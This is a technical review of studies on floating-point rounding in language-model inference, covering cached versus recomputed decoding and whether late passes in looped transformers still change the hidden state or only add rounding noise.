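The paper does not state whether the 1.15% refers to texts or to steps. It is unlikely to refer to texts, because 6 texts out of 600 would be 1.00% and 7 would be 1.17%. The 600 texts have 19,200 steps, and 221 changed steps would give 1.15%. Those changes would affect at most 221 texts, so at least 63% of the texts would have no change in their first 32 steps. In the main experiment, by contrast, at least half of the pairs differed at the first step counted. The two fp16 results are too far apart to come from the same comparison of the same models.

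The comparison run looks like ordinary fp16 rounding. In Khatri's fp16 runs, only 3.6% of texts had a different token at the twentieth position, so an average near 1% is plausible. Dividing the KL divergence by the share of changed steps gives 10 to 11 for all three models. We would expect this if the divergence was near zero while the texts agreed and around 10 after they differed. The value above 10 in the main experiment would then be normal for passes over different texts.

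Chodavarapu and Xu are therefore probably right that rounding causes the changes of about 1% and that fp32 removes them. But they report no fp32 version of the main experiment, so we can't tell from the rerun why every text differed there. They get their reduction of "more than eight orders of magnitude" by dividing the KL divergence from the main experiment by the fp32 value from the comparison run. Within the comparison run, the KL divergence falls by a factor of four to five million.

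### The accuracy gap and the patching test

In eight of nine conditions, the cached runs solved more problems than the uncached ones. The gap was largest when Mistral sampled from the 50 most likely tokens, where the cached runs solved 6.5% of problems and the uncached runs solved 1.7%. Chodavarapu and Xu take this as evidence of a systematic effect of fp16. They caution that the scores do not measure the models' ability, partly because the 128-token limit cut some answers short.

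The paper's significance test counts every greedy result five times. When each result is counted once, LLaMA-2 solved 23 problems with the cache and 14 without. A sign test then gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.19, depending on how many problems both passes solved. Mistral solved 46 with the cache and 14 without, which is significant whatever the overlap (p < 0.0001), so at least one of the gaps is real.

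A gap of this size, if it is real, is evidence against rounding, because both passes round and there is no obvious reason why one pass's errors should mostly produce wrong answers. The classifications made by Khatri's probes changed almost equally often in each direction (6,671 and 6,813 times). *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of inference software, found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered accuracy. Turning off the reuse of stored prompts raised one model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 3.54 points in one program and lowered it by 0.51 in another. These changes match seven questions and one question out of 198, the number in the benchmark's hardest subset.

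The uncached scores are also oddly similar, at 1.1% to 2.1% for three quite different models, so they may consist largely of lucky guesses. For Gemma with greedy decoding, the reported p-value of 0.43 is consistent with the cached pass solving 13 problems and the uncached pass 15, with only one problem solved by both. In Du and colleagues' comparison of bf16 and fp16, where accuracy was 27% and 28%, the two runs had 18 correct answers in common.

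Chodavarapu and Xu then tried to locate the difference by copying hidden states from the cached pass into the uncached one at the first step after prefill. This barely changed the divergence over 32 steps, with a median recovery of −0.019%. They conclude that the difference lies in the cache. They used the 600 of 700 problems with the highest KL divergence, so selection bias is a minor concern.

The larger problem is that the uncached pass discards the copied states at the next step, when it recalculates every hidden state from the tokens. If the divergence is the same at all 32 steps, even a perfect repair of the first step would recover only 3%. So a result near zero is likely wherever the difference arises. Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they reached their conclusion by elimination and propose swapping the caches directly as the next experiment.

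### What else could have differed?

A single programming mistake could produce most of these results. Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own generation loop to record the scores at every step. Suppose the uncached version read the full prompt once, then passed only the newest token to the model, as the cached version correctly does. Without a cache, the model would process that token with no text before it.

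The states after prefill would then be identical, the texts would diverge almost at once, and the uncached answers would be little better than guesses. The sharp rise in the second layer would also fit, because many models give the first token of a text a few very large entries in its hidden state, and a token with nothing before it is in the same position as a first token. Qasim and colleagues measured KL divergences of 7.5 to 14.1 when they discarded part of the cache, the same range as in the fp16 study.

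This explanation is a guess. It requires the comparison run to have used different code, because switching to fp32 would not have removed the mistake. Wrong position indices or a wrong attention mask could have similar effects. Chodavarapu and Xu's paper doesn't link to its code, so readers can't check.

Users of cached generation make mistakes like this fairly often. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, a user's own generation loop produced worse text with the cache, and a reply attributed the problem to that loop. In an older thread, *Outputs change if re-using KVCache (past_key_values) for model.forward and generation*, a reply attributed a similar discrepancy to 16-bit precision. But the cached text contains a question without its first word, which looks more like a lost token than a rounding error.

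Established libraries have such faults too. The Transformers commit *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* describes one in Qwen3.5, where some layers used their stored state only if a call contained exactly one new token. With several new tokens, these layers started from zero and ignored the earlier text. A cached pass with this fault performs a different computation, so higher precision would not remove the difference.

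### Why did the second study find exactly zero?

The argument in Qasim and colleagues starts from how a layer calculates keys and values. For a token at position p whose hidden state on entering the layer is h,

key = R_p W_k norm(h) and value = W_v norm(h),

where W_k and W_v are fixed weight matrices, norm is the layer's normalisation and R_p is the rotation that encodes the position. The hidden state therefore determines both vectors, and the cache contains no information that the hidden states lack. This part of the paper is correct, and it is why the two methods are equal in exact arithmetic.

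To test this, they ran a 24-token text through each model and recorded the keys, the values and the hidden states entering each layer. They then recalculated the keys and values from those hidden states. The recalculated keys and values matched the recorded ones exactly in every full-attention layer of all six models. The match held in bf16, fp16 and fp32, and in two models at lengths from 16 to 256 tokens.

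The zero is expected, since the test repeats the same operations on the same numbers in the same order. The proof of zero error covers only arithmetic "that preserves operation ordering". The test also takes the hidden states as given, so it can't show whether cached decoding and full recomputation produce the same hidden states, which is where different kernels would make a difference.

Two of the paper's other results show small differences when the calculation changes. Replacing the key and value matrices with products of smaller matrices gave a KL divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁴ at full rank, where the replacement discards nothing. The paper also compares ordinary caching with KV-Direct, its method of storing hidden states and recalculating keys and values when needed. That divergence was below 10⁻⁵, but the paper does not report it as exactly zero.

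The memory saving claimed for KV-Direct comes from storing one hidden state per token, which takes 5 KB in Gemma 3-4B, compared with 136 KB for the cache. But the formula needs the hidden state entering each of the 34 layers, and storing all of them would take 170 KB. If only one is stored, the program has to run the layers again to compute the others.

Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, fell from 49.2% with the cache to 25.0%, which is chance level, when the text was recomputed without it. Rounding can't explain a fall to chance level. Qasim and colleagues attribute it to the window-relative positions in the model's sliding-window layers, but the window is 1,024 tokens long and the recalculated keys were already wrong in the 24-token text. It is more likely that the recomputation applied the wrong rotation angles, because Gemma 3 uses different angles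 in its sliding-window and full-attention layers.

### Could the matching tokens be luck?

The generation test is more relevant because it compares the two methods from start to finish. When asked to explain why the sky is blue, each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it. The next table estimates how often all six models would do this if tokens changed as often as in other studies. This calculation is not from any of the papers.

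One of the rates comes from *ParaTTT* (2026), a paper on layers that keep a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. As a reference, the paper ran Gated DeltaNet, an existing layer of this kind, in bf16, once in chunks and once token by token. The two methods compute the same function and agreed on 99.0% to 99.3% of tokens.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Chance that all six texts match |
|---|---|---|
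| Khatri, bf16, two batch sizes | 25.8% of texts differ within 20 tokens | 7% |
| *ParaTTT*, bf16, chunks against single tokens | 0.7% to 1.0% of tokens differ | 16% to 28% |
| Khatri, fp16, two batch sizes | 3.7% of texts differ within 20 tokens | 71% |

For the first row, a text survives 20 tokens with probability 0.742. At a constant rate, it survives 30 tokens with probability 0.742^1.5 = 0.64, so the chance that all six texts survive is 0.64⁶, or about 0.07. For the second row, the six texts have 180 tokens in all, so the chance is between 0.99¹⁸⁰ and 0.993¹⁸⁰.

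These figures assume that the six texts are independent and that rates measured on other models, prompts and hardware apply here. Both assumptions are doubtful. All six models answered the same easy prompt, which may produce few near-ties. Three of them had 4-bit weights, and the Apple software may select kernels differently from Nvidia's. The two bf16 rows are the closest match in format, and under either one the six matches could still be luck. The six matches alone are compatible with a true divergence rate of up to 39% of texts.

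Qasim and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which KV-Direct matched ordinary caching for two models on five passages each, with 50 new tokens per passage. At the bf16 rates in the table, the chance of all ten texts matching is between 0.06% and 3%, so the matches are unlikely to be luck. They repeated the test with five cache sizes, but their prototype recalculates everything whatever the cache size, so the repeats probably don't count as separate trials.

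The two methods in this experiment were also unusually close numerically. By the quadratic rule, a KL divergence below 10⁻⁵ corresponds to typical score changes of less than 0.005, compared with 0.026 between bf16 and fp16 runs of TinyLlama. We would expect the tokens to match when the changes are this small, but they might not match for two methods with less similar kernels.

The HellaSwag results add little evidence. For the five models without sliding windows, KV-Direct gave the same answers as the full cache on all 500 questions. But accuracy was also unchanged when the model could attend to only the last 64 tokens, so the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect rounding. The paper links to its code, so other researchers can repeat the generation test with more prompts and on other hardware.

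### How different are the two in practice?

Cached decoding and full recomputation use matrices of different shapes, so the library may select different kernels for them. Du and colleagues point out that a cached step also reuses the stored keys and values for earlier tokens without recalculating them, so any rounding errors in them remain for the rest of the text.

In the forum thread *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user running a small model in bf16 found that scores with and without the cache differed from the second generated token onwards. A rounding difference should first appear there, because the first token comes from prefill in both cases. The largest score difference in Zhang's fp16 comparison, 0.02, is also about one rounding step for numbers between 16 and 32, where neighbouring fp16 values are 0.016 apart.

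The *ParaTTT* reference suggests a rough scale for bf16 of 7 to 10 changed tokens per thousand when both methods read the same text. This figure comes from a layer without an ordinary KV cache, so the rate for standard attention could be higher or lower.

A direct test would feed both passes the same tokens and compare their keys and values at every step. AWS's *KV Cache Analysis Design* describes a debugging tool that does this for a reference program and a program under test. It can also use a third run as a baseline to separate errors caused by the number format from other errors. Applying this test to the fp16 study would show whether the caches differ by a few units of u, as expected from rounding, or by about 1 at the first cached step, when both passes are still processing the same token. The second result would mean that the two programs compute different functions.

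## Does a further pass through a looped model still compute anything?

A looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer applies one block of layers again and again to the block's own output. In most current designs, a few ordinary layers first turn the text into vectors e. The shared block F then runs repeatedly,

h_r = F(h_{r−1}, e),

and a few final layers turn the last state into next-token scores. The user can choose the number of passes. Huginn, a released model with 3.5 billion parameters, normally runs 32. Every pass costs about the same, so it matters whether the later ones still do anything.

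In many of these models the state approaches a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself. Researchers usually track this with the relative change between passes r − 1 and r,

ρ_r = ‖h_r − h_{r−1}‖ / ‖h_{r−1}‖.

Successive passes through a looped model start from different hidden states, so the null hypothesis that their results differ only by rounding is normally false. It becomes nearly true as the states approach a fixed point, because the real change keeps shrinking while the rounding error does not. After enough passes, most of the difference is rounding error.

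### What rounding does near a fixed point

Suppose each pass multiplies the distance to the fixed point by κ, a number below 1. In exact arithmetic, the relative change shrinks at about the same rate and never reaches zero. In floating point, every pass also adds a new error. Wan and Chen (2026), in *RAMP*, study loops that run partly at low precision, and prove that

E_r ≤ κE_{r−1} + δ.

E_r is the distance from a run at the reference precision, and δ is the largest error that one low-precision pass can add. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds E_r by δ/(1 − κ), or 2.6δ if κ is 0.61. The error stays bounded but doesn't vanish, so the change between passes eventually does one of three things.

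- **It becomes exactly zero.** Suppose a program moves a bf16 number a quarter of the way to 1.5 in each pass, starting from 1. After 11 passes the number is 1.484375. The next step is exactly half the gap to the next bf16 number, and the tie rounds back down. The number stays there, 1% short of the fixed point.
- **It cycles among neighbouring numbers.** Suppose each pass multiplies the distance from 1.5 by −0.75. A number one gap above 1.5 should land three-quarters of a gap below, but it rounds to a full gap below. It then alternates between 1.5078 and 1.4922 forever, changing by 1% each time.
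- **It stops shrinking.** If the kernels are repeatable, a pass is a fixed function on a finite set of states, so the sequence must repeat eventually. With thousands of entries that can take longer than anyone runs the loop, and the change just levels off.

The level is easy to estimate roughly. If each pass adds an independent error of typical relative length η, the change between successive passes at the fixed point is

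η√(2/(1 + κ)),

which lies between η and 1.4η. A block of four layers has eight residual additions, so the depth estimate gives η = √8 × 0.4u = 1.1u, or 0.44% in bf16. The true level may be lower, because entries that no longer change also repeat their rounding errors, which then cancel in the difference.

### How fast do the passes converge?

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*. They trained a model with about 150 million parameters that repeats four of its twelve layers, using a random number of passes during training with a mean of 8. In fp32, the median relative change was 13% at pass 4, 1.7% at pass 8 and 0.014% at pass 32.

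The reported shrinkage factor of about 0.61 per pass fits passes 4 to 8, but the figures imply a factor of 0.82 from pass 8 to pass 32. At 0.61, the change at pass 32 would have been around 0.00001%, not 0.014%. One likely reason for the slowdown is that a loop shrinks the change faster in some directions than in others, so the slower directions make up most of what remains in later passes. Ordinary fp32 rounding is too small to explain the remaining change, since 0.014% is over 2,000 times u. If the GPU used TF32, however, rounding could account for a change of that size.

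The point at which the change would reach bf16's unit roundoff follows from

1.7% × 0.61ᵏ = 0.39%,

which gives k = 3, or pass 11. With the slower factor it would be about pass 15. A bf16 run of this model would therefore lose sight of the convergence soon after the eight passes it normally uses, and could not show the fall to 0.014%.

Leng and colleagues trained a second model, always with exactly eight passes. Its relative change never fell below 30% after pass 8, and its states cycled with a period of four passes. The loss matched its 8-pass value whenever the number of passes was a multiple of four and was 0.06 to 0.08 bits per byte higher otherwise. The changes between passes are millions of times larger than u in fp32, so this cycle, unlike the one in the rounding example, is part of the function the model learned. Leng and colleagues suspect that it arose because training sent gradients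 through only the last four passes.

Three other studies measured convergence on other models. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained 100-million-parameter models using Huginn's design, with a two-layer block. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, tested the released Huginn and four Parcae models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a 57-million-parameter model with a mean of eight passes.

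| Study | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | fp32 | Median change of 0.014% at pass 32 |
| Huang and colleagues | bf16 states, change calculated in fp32 | Median change of 0.33% and 0.23% at pass 64 in two models |
| Prairie and colleagues | bf16 | Curves that fall over 15 passes (Parcae) and 32 passes (Huginn) |
| Logan | Not stated | Absolute change falls from 24.7 at pass 2 to 0.030 at pass 16 |

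Calculating the change in fp32 does not remove the rounding already in the bf16 states. For a two-layer block, the estimated rounding noise is 0.8u to 1.1u, and Huang and colleagues report median changes of 0.8u and 0.6u. Rounding alone could therefore produce all the remaining change in a typical token's hidden state at pass 64. The curves from Prairie and colleagues have the same limit, because bf16 states can show convergence only down to the rounding level.

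The precision used in Logan's study is harder to determine. An appendix describes a bug that made runs labelled bf16 switch to fp32 without any visible error, so even a training run's label would not have been reliable evidence of its precision. Logan recommends logging the formats that actually reach the attention kernel.

Prairie and colleagues also trained matched models with either a random or a fixed number of passes, and only those trained with a random number converged. They then made every pass use the keys and values of the final pass. Validation perplexity rose by at most 0.02 in the converging models, but by 1.3 to 3.1 in the others. The converging models evidently did not need separate keys and values for their earlier passes.

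Convergence didn't guarantee that different runs would settle on the same state, though. In the two largest released Parcae models, the same substitution led to final states that differed by up to 177.5%.

### What can a 2% threshold separate?

Huang and colleagues count a token as converged from the first pass after which its relative change stays below 2%. They require at least four passes below that threshold and follow each token to pass 32 or 64. By this definition, more than 99% of tokens converged in both models, at a median of pass 7 in one and pass 11 in the other.

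In bf16, the 2% threshold is about 5u, or six to nine times the median change at pass 64. A token above it is therefore probably still changing for some reason other than rounding. Unusually sensitive tokens are the exception, since individual rounding differences in Khatri's data reached 8u after only three layers.

A change below 2% has no such clear reading. It could be rounding, or it could be real movement of 1% per pass, which would add up to 22% over 20 passes if it kept the same direction. A theorem by Prairie and colleagues limits the damage when the loop contracts. In exact arithmetic, if one pass moves the state by a distance s, then that pass and all later ones together move it by at most

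s/(1 − κ).

For a step of 2%, the limit is 5% when κ is 0.61, 11% when κ is 0.82 and 40% when κ is 0.95. The threshold is therefore informative only if the rate of convergence is also known. Prairie and colleagues caution that neither Parcae nor Huginn is guaranteed to contract everywhere.

Comparing passes that are further apart can help distinguish rounding noise from computation. Huang and colleagues compared keys and values five passes apart, and the median change fell from 1.23% at pass 25 to 0.59% at pass 160. Constant rounding noise would not halve, so part of the change at pass 25 was probably slow convergence.

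Aviss's second argument against rounding is incomplete near a fixed point. In that model, a learned coefficient controls how much of the previous state enters the next computation. All 333,312 coefficients were at least three times bf16's machine epsilon, or about 2.3%. But the input changes by the coefficient times the difference between the states. If that difference is 1% of an entry, a coefficient of 2.3% changes the entry by 0.023%, far less than one bf16 rounding, so large coefficients do not show that a late pass does anything.

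### Direction and length

Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, shows that the relative change can mislead even when rounding plays no part. One of the paper's models has six blocks and repeats each block before moving to the next. Kolokolov trained it with exactly two passes per block and then ran it with up to six passes per block. The direction of the states was settling, but their length grew by about 9% per pass, and the relative change stalled at 12% to 20%, which looks like a failure to converge.

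If a pass multiplies the length by g and the cosine distance between the two states is c, then

ρ² = (g − 1)² + 2gc.

At pass 6, g was 1.089 and c was 0.0031, which gives a ρ of 0.121. Kolokolov measured 0.124. More than half of ρ² comes from the growth in length, which normalisation removes before the next layer reads the state. The growth still has an indirect effect, because an update of a given size rotates a longer vector less.

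The direction was still changing by much more than the rounding level. A cosine distance of 0.0031 corresponds to a sideways movement of about 8%, or 20u in bf16. Kolokolov trained in bf16 and calculated these measures in fp32, but the precision hardly matters for changes this large.

The extra passes also made the predictions worse, so they were computing something. The loss rose from 2.92 with two passes to 4.06 with six in one training run, and to 3.43 in another.

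### Do late passes change the output?

Kolokolov concludes that a rule for stopping the loop should depend on the output rather than the hidden state. Designers differ on this. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) damps each step to prevent oscillation, and stops when the relative change in the largest coordinate falls below a tolerance or the step becomes too small. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts the same model but stops when the output distribution stabilises.

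Logan measured the state and the output after each pass. A token counts as moving if its next-token distribution changed by a KL divergence of more than 0.001.

| Pass | Mean change in the state | Mean KL divergence | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.7 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.00054 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.030 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

From pass 2 to pass 8, the state change falls 27-fold and the KL divergence falls about 720-fold, close to the square of 27, as the quadratic rule predicts. From pass 8 to pass 16, the state change falls 30-fold, but the divergence falls 64-fold rather than the predicted 900-fold. By then, a few tokens that converge slowly may dominate the average, or rounding in the scores may limit how small the divergence can get.

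The typical token had settled by pass 6, but one in ten was still changing at pass 8. Averaging over tokens hides this difference. When Logan stopped each token as soon as its output settled, the model averaged 4.94 passes per token and had the same loss as with eight passes for every token.

Wan and Chen found that passes 9 to 32 matter in Huginn. Stopping at pass 8 left the final state 36% away from its 32-pass value and raised the loss by 0.125 nats per token. The most likely next token matched the 32-pass result at only 83% of positions.

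In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) recorded Huginn's answers to 128 multiple-choice MMLU questions after each pass and compared them with its answers at pass 32.

| Earlier pass | Answers that differ from pass 32 | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 24 | 7 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 24 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The second half of the loop still changed 20 answers but did not make them more accurate. Rounding may have caused some of the last changes, where two answers were nearly tied, but counting the changed answers is not enough to tell.

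Rounding can also hide a change in the output. Luo and Yu examined 992 steps between passes, and the gaps between the answer scores stayed exactly the same in 74 of them in bf16 and in none at higher precision.

### Small steps in the same direction

A real movement can be smaller than the rounding noise of one pass and still matter, because steps in the same direction add up while independent errors partly cancel. For example, if each pass moves the state by 0.1% in one direction and adds an independent rounding error of 0.5%, and the loop shrinks neither, the total movement eventually exceeds the typical accumulated error.

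| Passes | Real movement | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |

Comparing states 100 passes apart reveals drift that no single pass would show. This drift can last only in directions that the loop barely contracts. In other directions, both the drift and rounding errors from earlier passes die out.

The angle between successive steps also helps distinguish steady drift from rounding noise. For a steady drift, the cosine between one step and the next is close to 1. For independent rounding errors around a fixed point, it is about −(1 − κ)/2, or −0.2 if κ is 0.61, because each pass partly undoes the error of the previous one.

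Rounding errors can be biased, so a steady direction doesn't prove real computation. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) studies models whose recurrent layers update a stored state once per token rather than once per pass. Storing that state in bf16 rounds it again at every token, so any bias can accumulate over a long text. The paper cites a fix to vLLM for a model in which this rounding led to runaway text. Rounding can also stop a real drift, as in the number that stuck at 1.484. Running the model in fp32 distinguishes these cases.

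### Testing a late pass

1. Choose the pass, texts and token positions in advance, and feed every run the same tokens. Huginn starts its loop from random numbers, so every run also needs the same starting state.
2. Measure the relative change between passes r − 1 and r, and record the changes in length and direction separately.
3. Save h_{r−1} and run pass r from it at several batch sizes. The spread of the results shows how much rounding error one pass adds.
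4. Run the whole loop in fp32 with the same rounded weights, and measure the same change.
5. Apply the final layers to h_{r−1} and h_r. Compare the logit margins and the loss with those from the rounding variants of step 3.

Step 3 perturbs a single pass because complete runs also include rounding errors from earlier passes. If errors are independent, the distance between two complete runs is 1/√(1 − κ) times the rounding-only change between successive passes. That factor is 1.6 if κ is 0.61 and 3.2 if κ is 0.9, so using the distance between complete runs as the noise floor could hide a real change.

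Wan and Chen showed how older errors fade. They ran most of the matrix multiplications in Huginn's loop in 8-bit floating point and compared the final state with that of a run entirely in bf16.

| Passes in 8 bits, then in bf16 | Difference in the final state |
|---|---|
| 32, then 0 | 8.18% |
| 24, then 8 | 2.65% |
| 16, then 16 | 1.91% |

Running the eight bf16 passes first instead of last left a difference of 8.15%, almost as large as with no bf16 passes, so the last passes matter most for the rounding error in the final state. Running the last eight passes in bf16 cut the difference to a third. At that rate, running the last 16 in bf16 would have left 0.9%, but it left 1.91%. The difference may shrink more slowly in some directions, which could explain the gap. Bf16 rounding could also explain it, because two runs with different histories keep making different rounding errors.

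The bf16 and fp32 measurements are most useful together.

| Change in bf16 | Change in fp32 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the floor | Around 10⁻⁶ or less | The state has reached a fixed point to within rounding |
| Near the floor | Well above the fp32 floor | Real movement that bf16 noise hides |
| Exactly zero | Well above the fp32 floor | Rounding erases the update |
| Well above the floor | About the same | The pass still changes the state |

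Even in the last case, only step 5 shows whether the change affects the predictions. The hidden state in Leng and colleagues' first model was still changing by 1.7% at pass 8, but running the model to pass 32 changed the loss by at most 0.0003 bits per byte.
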